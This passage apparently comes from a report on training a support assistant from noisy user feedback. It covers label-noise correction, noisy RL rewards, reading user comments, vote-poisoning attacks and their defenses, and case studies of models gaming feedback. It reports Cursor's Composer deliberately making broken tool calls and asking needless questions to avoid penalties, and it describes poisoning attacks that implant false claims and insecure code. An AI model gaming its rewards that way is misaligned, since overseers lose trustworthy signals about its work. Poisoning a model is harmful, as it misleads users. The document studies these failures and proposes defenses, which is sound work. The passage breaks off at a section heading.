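Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions, so wrong labels often have a high loss early in training. *Co-teaching* (2018), by Bo Han and colleagues, uses this to filter data by training two networks at once. Each picks low-loss examples for the other to train on, so a network is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. The method assumes that hard-to-fit labels are probably wrong.

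That assumption is risky when complaints are rare but correct. Suppose refund answers get 950 upvotes and 50 downvotes. Twenty of the downvotes are mistakes, and thirty come from customers in a country where the refund menu is different. A model that hasn't learned to distinguish that country predicts 95 percent approval everywhere. Its loss is −ln 0.95 = 0.05 on each upvote and −ln 0.05 = 3.0 on each downvote. Discarding the 5 percent of votes with the highest loss removes all 50 downvotes, including the 30 correct ones, so the refund answers look perfect. The next version gives those customers the same wrong directions, and the filter removes their complaints again.

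In Pan and colleagues' tests on HelpSteer, co-teaching reached an R² of only 0.01, although this was still better than no correction.

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021) introduced, uses a different threshold for each label. The company divides its data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. Suppose the predicted probability of a good answer averages 90 percent among upvoted answers. The method then treats a downvote as a probable mistake if the model gave that answer more than a 90 percent chance of being good. For upvotes, the threshold is the average predicted probability of a bad answer among downvoted answers. The company can estimate the error rates by counting the probable mistakes, and it can remove or review the most suspicious labels.

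Separate thresholds help when the model is generally less confident about bad answers than good ones. But the method assumes that error rates depend only on whether an answer is good or bad, and it relies on the model's predictions. With this threshold, it would flag all 50 complaints about refunds. Using the method to choose what to review is safer than using it to decide what to delete, since a person reading those 50 complaints would probably notice that most came from one country.

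### Label smoothing and robust losses

Label smoothing keeps all the votes but trains toward less extreme targets, such as 0.9 for a thumbs-up and 0.1 for a thumbs-down instead of 1 and 0. With the usual loss, each vote moves the prediction in proportion to the gap between the prediction and the target. If the model already predicts 0.9, further upvotes have no effect, while the gap for a downvote is 0.8 instead of 0.9, so a rare complaint keeps most of its influence.

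Smoothing prevents overconfidence but doesn't correct the labels. On average, the smoothed targets have the same effect as reversing 10 percent of the votes at random, so model B would still beat model A.

Similar methods exist for comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and raters choose the wrong answer with probability e. Two variants of DPO use this error rate in opposite ways:

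- Conservative DPO smooths the label: (1 − e) × L(A better) + e × L(B better).
- Robust DPO applies the correction of Natarajan and colleagues with equal error rates: [(1 − e) × L(A better) − e × L(B better)] / (1 − 2e).

If the error rate e is 20 percent, the conservative version gives the rater's choice a weight of 0.8 and the opposite choice 0.2, while the robust version gives them 1.33 and −0.33. A rare but correct preference therefore counts for less under the conservative version, and more under the robust one, than it would without correction. Both apply one error rate to every comparison, so neither removes a bias toward flattery.

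Other losses limit the influence of comparisons that strongly contradict the model. Suppose the model scores B three points above A, but a rater prefers A. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. If the loss is instead the probability the model assigns to the rater choosing B, the magnitude is only 0.045, about a twentieth as much. This protects the model from absurd labels, but it almost eliminates the influence of correct complaints about the model's confident mistakes.

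Noise-robust methods can also do worse than ordinary ones when their assumptions fail. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in preference-based reinforcement learning where the label errors depended on features of the behavior being judged. A leading noise-robust method deteriorated significantly in some of these settings, and a method with no explicit noise correction often did better.

### How much noise reinforcement learning tolerates

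Researchers can measure the effect of wrong rewards most precisely on programming and math problems. A program checks each answer, so researchers can add a known number of errors to the rewards and still test the final model with correct labels. The conclusions of recent experiments of this kind seem to conflict.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems. In their theory, the direction of learning depends on 1 − d − u, the same quantity that appears in the corrected loss. If it is positive, errors slow learning but don't change its final outcome. If it is zero, the model doesn't improve systematically, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. These results assume there is no KL penalty; with one, the model settles at an intermediate level that depends on the errors.

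In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and drew new errors each time a problem came up.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) gave the checker the model's own wrong answers to math problems as reference answers. Earlier researchers had used such data and reported little harm. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4 percent of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and removed them. They also corrected a set of 600 database-query examples, 62 percent of which human annotators had got wrong, and compared training on the original and corrected versions.

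| Study | Type of error | Rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Random, one answer at a time | 20% of wrong answers accepted, 10% of right ones rejected | 18.6% of problems solved, against 20.8% with correct rewards |
| Rad and colleagues | Same | 70% of right answers rejected | 16.0% solved |
| Rad and colleagues | Same | 70% of wrong answers accepted | 14.6% solved |
| Rad and colleagues | Same | 60% of wrong answers accepted, 50% of right ones rejected | 0.2% solved, against 12.8% before training |
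| Plesner and colleagues | All results for a problem reversed together | 20% | Within 1 point of training with correct rewards |
| Plesner and colleagues | Same | 30% | About 2 points lower |
| Plesner and colleagues | Results reversed one answer at a time | 10% | Best score 3.6 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Model's own mistakes as reference answers | 10% | 1.5 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Same | 100% | 9.8 points lower |
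| Zhu and Kang | Annotators' mistakes in database queries | 62% | 5.7–12.1% lower accuracy |

At low error rates, the results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's model lost 1.5 points at a 10 percent error rate. At 20 percent, Plesner and colleagues estimated a change with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Rad and colleagues stopped training after 1,410 steps, when every noisy run was still behind, so they did not show that noisy training eventually catches up.

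The type of error explains much of the remaining disagreement. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same problem. Reversing all the labels in a group together exactly reverses these comparisons, so the average signal shrinks by the same factor of 1 − 2p as before. But reversing labels individually can create a signal where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are right, they should get equal scores and have no effect. If one is mislabeled as wrong, GRPO pushes strongly against it, with a score of −2.6. When each label has a 10 percent chance of being reversed, at least one of the eight labels is wrong 57 percent of the time.

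Wrong reference answers do more lasting damage because they are the same every time the problem comes up. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, these answers also matched mistakes the model was already inclined to make. The model's average reward during training was 149 percent higher with the wrong reference answers than with the right ones, because repeating a familiar mistake was easier than finding a correct solution.

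Tolerance for label errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which reversing the rewards for 40 percent of questions reduced one model's final math score only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent, while another model collapsed when 30 percent were reversed. In a different study, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. An error rate that is safe for one model and training setup may therefore be unsafe for another.

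The worst errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. In arithmetic tasks by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent when the checker was correct. An error that rewarded a trigger only half the time did no such harm, because using the trigger didn't earn enough reward. Flattery that reliably earns upvotes for bad answers is more like the "python" error than like customers' accidental rating mistakes, although customers are less predictable than a program.

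Corrections work for some of these errors. In another study from the survey, Cai and colleagues sent about 10 percent of rejected answers to a small second model to estimate how often the checker rejected correct ones. Correcting for this rate raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real checkers, corrections of this kind gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang found that the same correction gave no consistent improvement when reference answers were wrong, even with the true error rates, because the errors were tied to particular questions and not spread at random. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the correction on an error that the model could learn to trigger.

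## Deciding whether a user's words are clear enough to learn from

A vote arrives as a yes or a no. Much of what customers tell the support assistant arrives as ordinary sentences, which a program has to turn into labels before anyone can estimate how often the labels are wrong. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to cancel an order, reads the reply, and writes: "Thanks, but I meant the other order. Do you ship to Norway?" (The assistant's conversations and numbers in this section are invented.) The company has four decisions to make:

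1. Does the message contain feedback? The remark about the other order does, and the question about Norway doesn't.
2. Is the feedback good or bad? The message opens with thanks, but the customer is reporting a mistake.
3. What should the feedback change? It might concern only this order, or it might mean that the assistant should always check which order a customer has in mind.
4. Is the message clear enough to train on? If not, the company can abstain, which means learning nothing from it.

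If a program gets each of the first three decisions right 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, only 73 percent of its labels are right on all three. The company can try to keep the worst of the wrong labels out of training by having the program abstain.

### How often people comment, and how often a model notices

Liu and colleagues labeled the follow-up messages in 109 conversations by hand. The conversations came from WildChat, a log of chats that people agreed to share in exchange for free access to GPT models, and from LMSYS, a log from a site people mainly use to compare models. The labels covered praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something the answer left out.

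In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. In LMSYS, the counts were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Praise was rare. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary traffic, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study's collection of feedback examples. The paper's accuracy tables also imply inconsistent rates of feedback, about two-thirds of messages in one table and only about a quarter in another.

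The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to label the messages. On short excerpts, it correctly judged whether a message contained feedback 81 percent of the time. On whole conversations, it found only 36 percent of the messages with feedback, and 61 percent of the messages it flagged actually contained any. When it also had to separate praise from criticism, only 26 percent of its "praise" labels and 30 percent of its "criticism" labels were correct. People found the task easier. When two annotators labeled messages as praise, criticism or neither, their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Newer models probably do better, but if a company trained on labels like these, most of them would be wrong.

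### Praise that is not a verdict

Even a correctly detected compliment can be a bad label. In LMSYS, Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety training, and that users praised the model to encourage it to perform harmful tasks. These users really were pleased, so reading their messages more carefully would not help. The company has to screen the request before it counts the praise.

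Because of this, the researchers concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, sometimes from scratch and sometimes after reading the complaint, and trained two older 7-billion-parameter models on the rewrites. These are the results for one of them, Vicuna, with WildChat data:

| Training data | MT-Bench (short questions) | WildBench (long, detailed requests) |
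|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original answers, favoring praised ones over criticized ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Random answers, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Criticized answers, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Criticized answers, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best result on short questions but the worst on long ones. Favoring praised answers over criticized ones, the method closest to training on votes, barely raised scores on the first test and lowered them on the second. The other model, Mistral, improved on both tests with every kind of WildChat data. On WildBench, however, the rewrites that used complaints again scored much lower than the random ones (31.8 against 56.2).

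Liu and colleagues suggest that learning from complaints teaches a model to infer wishes the user has not stated, which helps when a question is vague but makes responses worse when the request is already fully specified. If so, the complaints contained useful information, but the training applied it too widely.

### What a comment should change

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, tackle this problem with a method called SLIFT. It splits each message into single points and compares each point with the original request. Suppose a customer asks how to return a lamp, and the assistant gives a deadline of 14 days. The customer replies that the deadline is 30 days, asks for the steps as a list, and wants to know where another parcel is. SLIFT would sort the three points as follows:

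- The deadline is a "Fix", because every correct answer to the original question needs the right deadline.
- The list is a "Spec", because it suits the request but a correct answer could do without it.
- The parcel is a "Null", because it says nothing about how to answer the original question.

The sorting model receives the request with one point at a time. Its instructions include a warning that a user asking for something later does not show that the original request required it.

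SLIFT then trains two adapters on the same frozen model. The first learns only from Fixes and changes the assistant's default behavior. The frozen model reads the correction and recalculates how likely each token of the old answer should have been, and the adapter learns to give those probabilities without seeing the correction. The second adapter learns from Specs. It reads a request and the first adapter's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or proposes a specific change. Nulls have no effect on the first adapter and give the second no change to propose.

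An 8-billion-parameter model classified 19 percent of the points in real WildChat conversations as Fixes, 43 percent as Specs and 38 percent as Nulls. A company that treated every point as a correction would misapply about four out of five. The classification is also imperfect, since a second language model agreed with 83 to 85 percent of the labels.

Training on these conversations with SLIFT raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 65.9 to 69.7 percent. Three methods that learned from each message as a whole lowered the score to between 63.5 and 65.0 percent. Some of the difference between SLIFT and these methods may come from the training settings, since two of the three used a learning rate 25 times as high and made up to eight passes through the data instead of two.

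The comparisons within SLIFT are cleaner. Sending Fixes and Specs through the same adapter reduced the score to 67.6 percent. Training the second adapter without any examples of leaving an answer alone reduced it to 57.6 percent, far below the untrained model. An assistant that learns to improve answers without learning when to leave them alone can make good answers worse.

Li and colleagues also had a language model check whether users' first comments were relevant, specific, informative about the problem and possible to act on. In the real conversations, 50 percent of the comments met all four conditions, compared with 97 percent in a benchmark with simulated users. Experiments with simulated users may therefore overstate how much a company could learn from real ones.

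### Training every night on accepted attempts

Kongsilp used simulated users to study what happens when a model learns from its users every night for weeks, which is hard to study with real logs. In most of the 127 runs, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop where it had to find and buy a product that matched a request. A simulated shopper reacted to each attempt. A "judge", which could be a rule or a model, then chose which attempts would become lessons. Each night the software trained an adapter on the new lessons and some recent ones, and the updated model attempted the next day's tasks.

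The first experiment compared four judges and a model that never learned. The score is the average reward, from 0 to 100, on 50 tasks kept out of training. The model started at about 13.

| Judge | What the judge used | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the shopper gave, read without error | 42 |
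| Self-judgment | The model's own record of the attempt | 27 |
| Self-judgment with feedback | The same record and the shopper's words | 23 |
| None | No training | 14 |

Models judged by the true outcome reached a score of 62 within a week and stayed there. One such run lasted a year and stayed between 55 and 64 after learning the task. Models that judged themselves also learned quickly, averaging 55 on day 7 without the shopper's words and 45 with them, but all of them then declined. In five runs of a year each, models that judged themselves with the shopper's words peaked at about 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level by day 14, and ended the year at an average of 5, with three of the five at zero. Four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, did not stop the decline.

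A likely reason is that between 17 and 47 percent of the self-judged lessons were failed attempts. But the better self-judging runs did not clearly have a lower share of failures than the worse ones, so failed attempts may not be the whole explanation.

The stated-verdict runs accepted no failures, but they accepted at most seven lessons each in two weeks. Three of them still reached 54 to 61, while two stayed between 14 and 19. A few lessons could have such a large effect because the skill was simple. Before training, the model bought something in only 19 percent of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something in 99 percent. The purchases matched the requests no better than before, with an average reward of 63 instead of 67. Multiplying the purchase rate by the average reward gives 0.19 × 67 = 13 before training and 0.99 ×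 63 = 62 after it, so the entire gain came from learning to complete a purchase. A support assistant has subtler things to learn, so it might not show the fast gains or the sudden collapses described below.

### Thanks for trying

As an alternative to self-judgment, Kongsilp used a second small model to interpret the shopper's reactions. It was given the request, what the shopper did next and what the shopper wrote, but never the attempt or its result. This second model stayed frozen, so the model being trained could not change how it was judged. When the shopper reacted plainly, the runs averaged 40 on day 14.

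Kongsilp then made the shopper more realistic. When the model bought nothing, this shopper gave up half the time, often politely. In one case, the shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. A new version of the reader gave this reaction the highest possible score, with 92 percent confidence, and the failed attempt became a training example.

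Three of the five runs learned from one to three such farewells on the first night. They scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14, close to the 62 from training on true outcomes.

A collapsed model cannot easily recover. It stops buying things, so nearly every attempt fails, and half of those failures end with a farewell that the reader may again mistake for approval. In the three collapsed runs, 96 to 100 percent of all lessons were failed attempts. The training also gave failures extra weight, because each step counted as a separate example and a failed attempt could run to 15 steps, while a successful one took three or four. When the experiment was repeated with each attempt counted once and training delayed until there were five new lessons, two of five runs still collapsed.

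The next version of the reader worked in two steps. It first judged whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and abstained if it wasn't. Sarcasm, silence, grudging acceptance and thanks for the effort all counted as unclear. If the verdict was clear, the reader chose a score of 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for partly wrong or 0 for wrong. There was no middle score, so it had to choose a side or abstain. It also abstained if its confidence was below 80 percent in the first step or 70 percent in the second.

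On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, the old reader counted 15.8 percent of farewells and polite complaints as success, while the new one counted 1.0 percent. But the new reader recognized only 59 percent of plain acceptances, such as a short "ok, thanks", down from 70 percent.

Using a larger model to read the reactions would not necessarily solve the problem. The training labels came from a 32-billion-parameter model, which had also written some of the more difficult reactions. When it labeled its own reactions, it marked about half of the politely unhappy ones and half of the sarcastic ones as approval.

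### Two good weeks, then a decline

With the two-question reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, compared with 63 for training on true outcomes. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single polite farewell on the first night. The other four then declined too, to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, which was roughly where they had started.

These four runs had few examples to learn from. The reader accepted about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 when acceptance depended on the true outcome, because it recognized only 10 to 13 percent of the model's successes. Bad examples do not explain this decline, since only 2 to 10 percent of the accepted examples were failures.

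It is unknown why scarce lessons would make a model worse instead of just slower to improve. Runs in earlier experiments held their gains with even fewer lessons, but only for two weeks. The model may have trained too long on the same few examples, because each night's training included the most recent 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 new lessons a day, a lesson stays in that set for about two days, while at two a day it stays for about three weeks. Kongsilp did not test this explanation, but proposes training on true outcomes with a limit of two lessons a day. If those runs also lost their gains, scarcity would be the cause.

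Across 97 of the two-week runs, the share of failures among a run's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score, where −1 would mean that a run with a higher share always had a lower score. This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from. Leaving out the runs trained on true outcomes weakens it to −0.61.

The first night gives better evidence because all the runs began at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs that used some version of the reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed, although one that never accepted a lesson ended at 6.

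The experiments have other weaknesses. Most comparisons rest on three to five runs each. Kongsilp wrote the realistic shopper's behavior, and the labeling guide for the two-question reader included an example almost identical to the farewell about the loafers, so the reader's success with that shopper was not an independent test. The runs also differed in more than their judges. Except in runs judged by the true outcome, the model got a second try after a rejected attempt and trained on the comparison if that try succeeded. This extra training may have caused some of the decline.

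### When customers cannot see the result

The WebShop shopper always knew what the model had bought, but support customers often don't know whether the assistant has done what it promised. Kongsilp tested the second situation with τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database. The simulated customer sees only the conversation.

In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it and left satisfied. The two-question reader gave the reaction full marks with 99 percent confidence. That score accurately reflected the customer's satisfaction, but the customer was wrong about whether the task was done.

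Over 30 days, 80 percent of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. After a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on the accepted conversations, the share of test tasks it completed fell from 23 to 4 percent overall and from 25 to 2 percent on airline tasks. Training on true outcomes raised the airline share from 28 to 35 percent, but the overall share still fell from 23 to 13 percent. About three-quarters of the training examples in those runs came from airline tasks. Each kind of training was run only three times, with no runs without training for comparison, so the smaller changes could be chance.

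In retail conversations recorded before any training, the reader found approval after 50 percent of successes and only 6 percent of failures. That approval is still an unreliable signal for small models, because they rarely succeed at these tasks. If an agent completes 10 tasks out of 100, the reader accepts 5 successes and about 5 failures, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. With a more capable agent that completes 80 out of 100, the same reader would accept 40 successes and about 1 failure.

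On airline tasks, the reader detected approval more often after failures (30 percent) than after successes (6 percent). No threshold on the reader's confidence can fix a signal that is reversed like this. One likely reason for the reversal is that the agent should refuse some airline requests, and customers are less inclined to thank an agent for refusing. Users in the LMSYS logs similarly praised harmful compliance, though the airline customers meant no harm.

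The support company can judge this better than the customer because it can look up whether the order was canceled. It could use customers' words for things they can judge immediately, such as whether the instructions were clear, and its own records for the rest. Where no record exists, it can wait for later reactions, such as a complaint when the parcel arrives anyway.

### Fewer lessons or cleaner ones

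How strict the company should be depends on how often the assistant fails. The two versions of Kongsilp's reader show this. The older, lenient one accepted 70 percent of plain acceptances and 15.8 percent of polite reactions to failure. The newer, strict one accepted 59 percent and 1.0 percent. Suppose 200 customers respond to the support assistant in one of these two ways:

| Reactions | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
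|---|---|---|
| 100 acceptances, 100 polite reactions to failure | 86 lessons, 18% of them wrong | 60 lessons, 2% of them wrong |
| 20 acceptances, 180 polite reactions to failure | 42 lessons, 67% of them wrong | 14 lessons, 13% of them wrong |

When the assistant fails often, the lenient reader mostly trains it to repeat its failures. As the assistant improves, the strict reader's advantage shrinks, while the strict reader still discards many good examples. The company could start with a strict reader and loosen it once checks against its own records show that most answers succeed. A strict reader also limits the assistant to learning from customers who speak plainly.

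Another response to scarcity is to learn more from each reaction. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do a task once and receive one comment and one score. The method saves a copy of the files before the task starts. Once the user has responded, the remaining steps happen out of the user's view. The agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies. A frozen version of the original model reads the task, the delivered work and the feedback, and writes a list of marking criteria. It then marks the seven new attempts against the list, and training favors those that score above the group's average.

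On new AI research tasks of the same kind, a small model's score rose from 21.3 to 41.2. Learning from the single delivered attempt and its score raised the score to 37.0, or 38.4 with twice as many training updates. When the model wrote its criteria from the task alone, without the user's feedback, it reached 37.4, so the feedback added about 4 of the 20 points gained. The method took about a third longer than learning from the single attempt. It also works only if the task can be repeated safely, so the support company would need a copy of its order system where the assistant could cancel orders without consequences.

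The criteria also gave some protection against bad feedback. In a shorter experiment, Tan and colleagues made 80 percent of the comments deliberately misleading but left the numerical scores accurate. The model scored 29.0, about the same as the 28.2 it reached without any feedback, because the criteria still drew on the task and the files. In one case, though, a misleading instruction to reverse the ranking and put the lowest average first ended up in the criteria, where such an error affects the marking of all seven attempts.

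The simulated user in these experiments was a larger model with access to hidden marking criteria, so it could tell whether the work was right. The method has not been tested on a customer who sincerely thanks the model for a cancellation that never happened. It also learns from every comment it receives, and Tan and colleagues leave how to decide which ones to ignore to future work.

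## Preventing users and the model from gaming the feedback

The customer who thanked an agent for a cancellation that never happened made an honest mistake. Some misleading feedback is strategic. Users may vote dishonestly to change the model for everyone, and a model can learn to earn good reactions without doing good work. A company can limit how much each user's votes count, but that doesn't help against the model, which will keep using a shortcut for as long as the reward favors it. (The support assistant's numbers and the rewards in the worked examples are invented.)

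### False votes from ordinary accounts

Spam filters had this problem long before chatbots did. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. According to Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), spammers made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail.

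Chatbot users can only vote on what the model writes, which might make them less dangerous. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives. The simulated attacker had an ordinary account, got the model to state a falsehood some of the time, and voted for the falsehood when it appeared. The paper's main results come from a 7-billion-parameter model, with a check on a second model of the same size. In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

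| What the attacker promoted | Model picks the false or insecure option | Model produces it in answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of a made-up animal | 5% before, 51–65% after | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

The model's score on a general knowledge benchmark stayed at about 60 percent in the animal experiment, so the benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

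The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 did not make it repeat the false claims, though in a preliminary run with 5,000 out of 10,000, it repeated them 16 percent of the time. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write both secure and insecure versions of the program, and training only had to change which one it was more likely to write. The attack also depended on the training method. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single votes. Hillel and colleagues describe the effect under DPO as comparable, but their DPO figures are much lower, at 11 percent for forced choices and 5 percent for open questions.

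The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Even with 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model picked the false news 73 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all move the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other subjects and doesn't counteract them. A support assistant may be somewhat better protected, since honest customers also vote on its answers about refunds. The main experiments didn't test any defenses, so the evidence for the ones below comes from arithmetic and experience with other systems.

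### Limiting what one account can contribute

Suppose one account casts 200 of the day's 4,000 votes, all to make the support assistant say the refund deadline is 90 days instead of 30. Every other vote comes from a different customer, and only 40 of those are about the deadline. Bursztein recommends either capping the number of examples from each user or giving less weight to each additional one. The company could count at most five votes per account, or count an account's second vote as half a vote, its third as a third of a vote, and so on.

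| Rule | Attacker's total weight | Share of all votes | Share of votes on the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 5% | 83% |
| Five votes per account | 5 | 0.13% | 11% |
| Declining weights | 5.9 | 0.15% | 13% |
| Five votes per account, attacker has 40 accounts | 200 | 5% | 83% |

The attacker's share of all votes looks harmless even without a cap, so the company has to check each topic separately. The cap also has to cover the whole period of the training data. If a five-vote cap resets every day, an attacker can cast 200 votes in 40 days. The cap should apply to training examples as well as votes, because five votes on 15-turn conversations could produce 75 examples if the company makes a separate example of every turn.

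As the last row shows, a cap mainly makes an attack more expensive. Bursztein blames the widespread use of such limits for an active black market in accounts. Some attackers don't need fake accounts. In 2017, a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking.

Capping the total weight of votes on each topic limits an attack that uses many accounts. Suppose votes on the refund deadline can have a total weight of at most 80 a day, twice the usual number. The attacker's 40 accounts and the 40 honest customers cast 240 votes, so each counts as a third of a vote. The attacker still has 83 percent of the weight, but that weight falls from 200 to 67. This should help if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But if the refund page breaks and 300 customers complain, their complaints also count as only 80 votes.

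Topics with few votes need the most protection. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attack on a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The attacker tried to raise a low-ranked model that had 2,443 votes. If the attacker could always recognize the model's answers, it took 126 more votes to move the model up one place and 1,246 to move it up 50. If the attacker recognized the answers only 90 percent of the time, moving it up 50 places took 1,383 votes.

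### Reputations, duplicates and sudden clusters

The company could also give more weight to people whose past votes proved reliable. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested such a system in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. Community Notes lets users of the social network X write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Its algorithm removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings by 10,750 people.

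The filter worked well while fewer than about 10 percent of raters were dishonest. At about 12 percent, raters who independently and consistently marked down helpful notes shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer detected them. The system then published only unhelpful notes.

The algorithm also made many mistakes when everyone was honest. With ratings spread as thinly as on X, at about 92 per simulated note, it withheld more than 40 percent of the helpful notes in every condition. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it withheld 1.3 percent, although the notes in that test also varied less in quality. Most of the support assistant's answers have at most one rating, so the company would have to base reputations on staff checks or on votes about similar questions. Either method could again discount correct complaints about rare faults.

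Removing duplicates stops an attacker from gaining influence by submitting the same conversation hundreds of times. But it can also discard honest feedback, because hundreds of customers ask where their parcel is in almost the same words. Matching text is also a weak defense, because Hillel and colleagues' attack worked at least as well when the requests varied in wording.

Quarantine means keeping a sudden cluster of votes out of training until someone has looked at it. If answers about the refund deadline normally get 40 votes a day, the count typically varies by about 6 by chance, so the company might hold any day's votes above 65. This would stop an attacker who casts 200 votes at once but not one who casts 20 a day for ten days. Many clusters will be real complaints, such as those caused by a broken page, so the company should show held votes to staff immediately. Holding real complaints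 for too long brings back the delay that can make a model swing between opposite faults.

Besides looking for suspicious votes, the company can check for damage by asking the old and new versions the same factual questions and checking every changed answer against its policies. This works no matter how many accounts the attacker used. The questions should include forced choices, which in Hillel and colleagues' experiments revealed false claims that never appeared in open answers. Someone has to keep the list of facts up to date, and the check misses anything not on it. It would also miss insecure code, which needs a security scan. A more thorough solution is to have the assistant look up the deadline in the company's policy and use votes only to improve how it explains the answer.

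### How Composer avoided bad marks

A model can find a weakness in the feedback without an attacker's help. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, did so at least twice. Cursor can release a new version about every five hours. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor converts billions of tokens of interaction into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the checkpoint before releasing it. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano called this kind of training "pretty inefficient" because each update has to be very large and processors sit idle while feedback comes in.

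In the A/B test described earlier, which used Composer 1.5, more edits survived and users complained less. But Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways Composer learned to avoid penalties.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this guaranteed it would not be penalized.

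Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 20 percent chance of completing a task. Trying earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. An example with a broken call is discarded, which has the same effect on training as a reward of 0, so making a broken call is better than trying. The same is true of any task with less than an even chance of success. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, which earn −1, so trying is never worse. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the behavior.

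The support company could easily make the same mistake. If it left every conversation that the assistant transferred to a human agent out of the feedback, the assistant could avoid bad marks by transferring all the difficult customers. Leaving unclear reactions unscored carries a similar risk. If clear complaints count against the model, it may learn to provoke unclear reactions instead.

Composer's second shortcut was to ask questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some of those questions were probably useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less often, and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable. It has not published the new formula.

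This behavior can look like an improvement. Suppose Composer edits code for all 100 requests it receives, and 80 of the edits survive. It then starts asking questions about the 40 riskiest requests and edits code only for the other 60, and 57 of those edits survive. The survival rate rises from 80 to 95 percent, but the number of useful edits falls from 80 to 57. Cursor's published A/B results include the survival of edits but not how often each version made them.

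*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rewarding appropriate questions and penalizing excessive ones. The right balance is hard to find, and a reward can also lead a model to ask too few questions. Meta's chatbots asked fewer after training on love reactions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate tests for the two mistakes, one for how the model handles ambiguous requests and one to check that it doesn't edit code when the user only wanted an answer.

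### Do real users make cheating harder?

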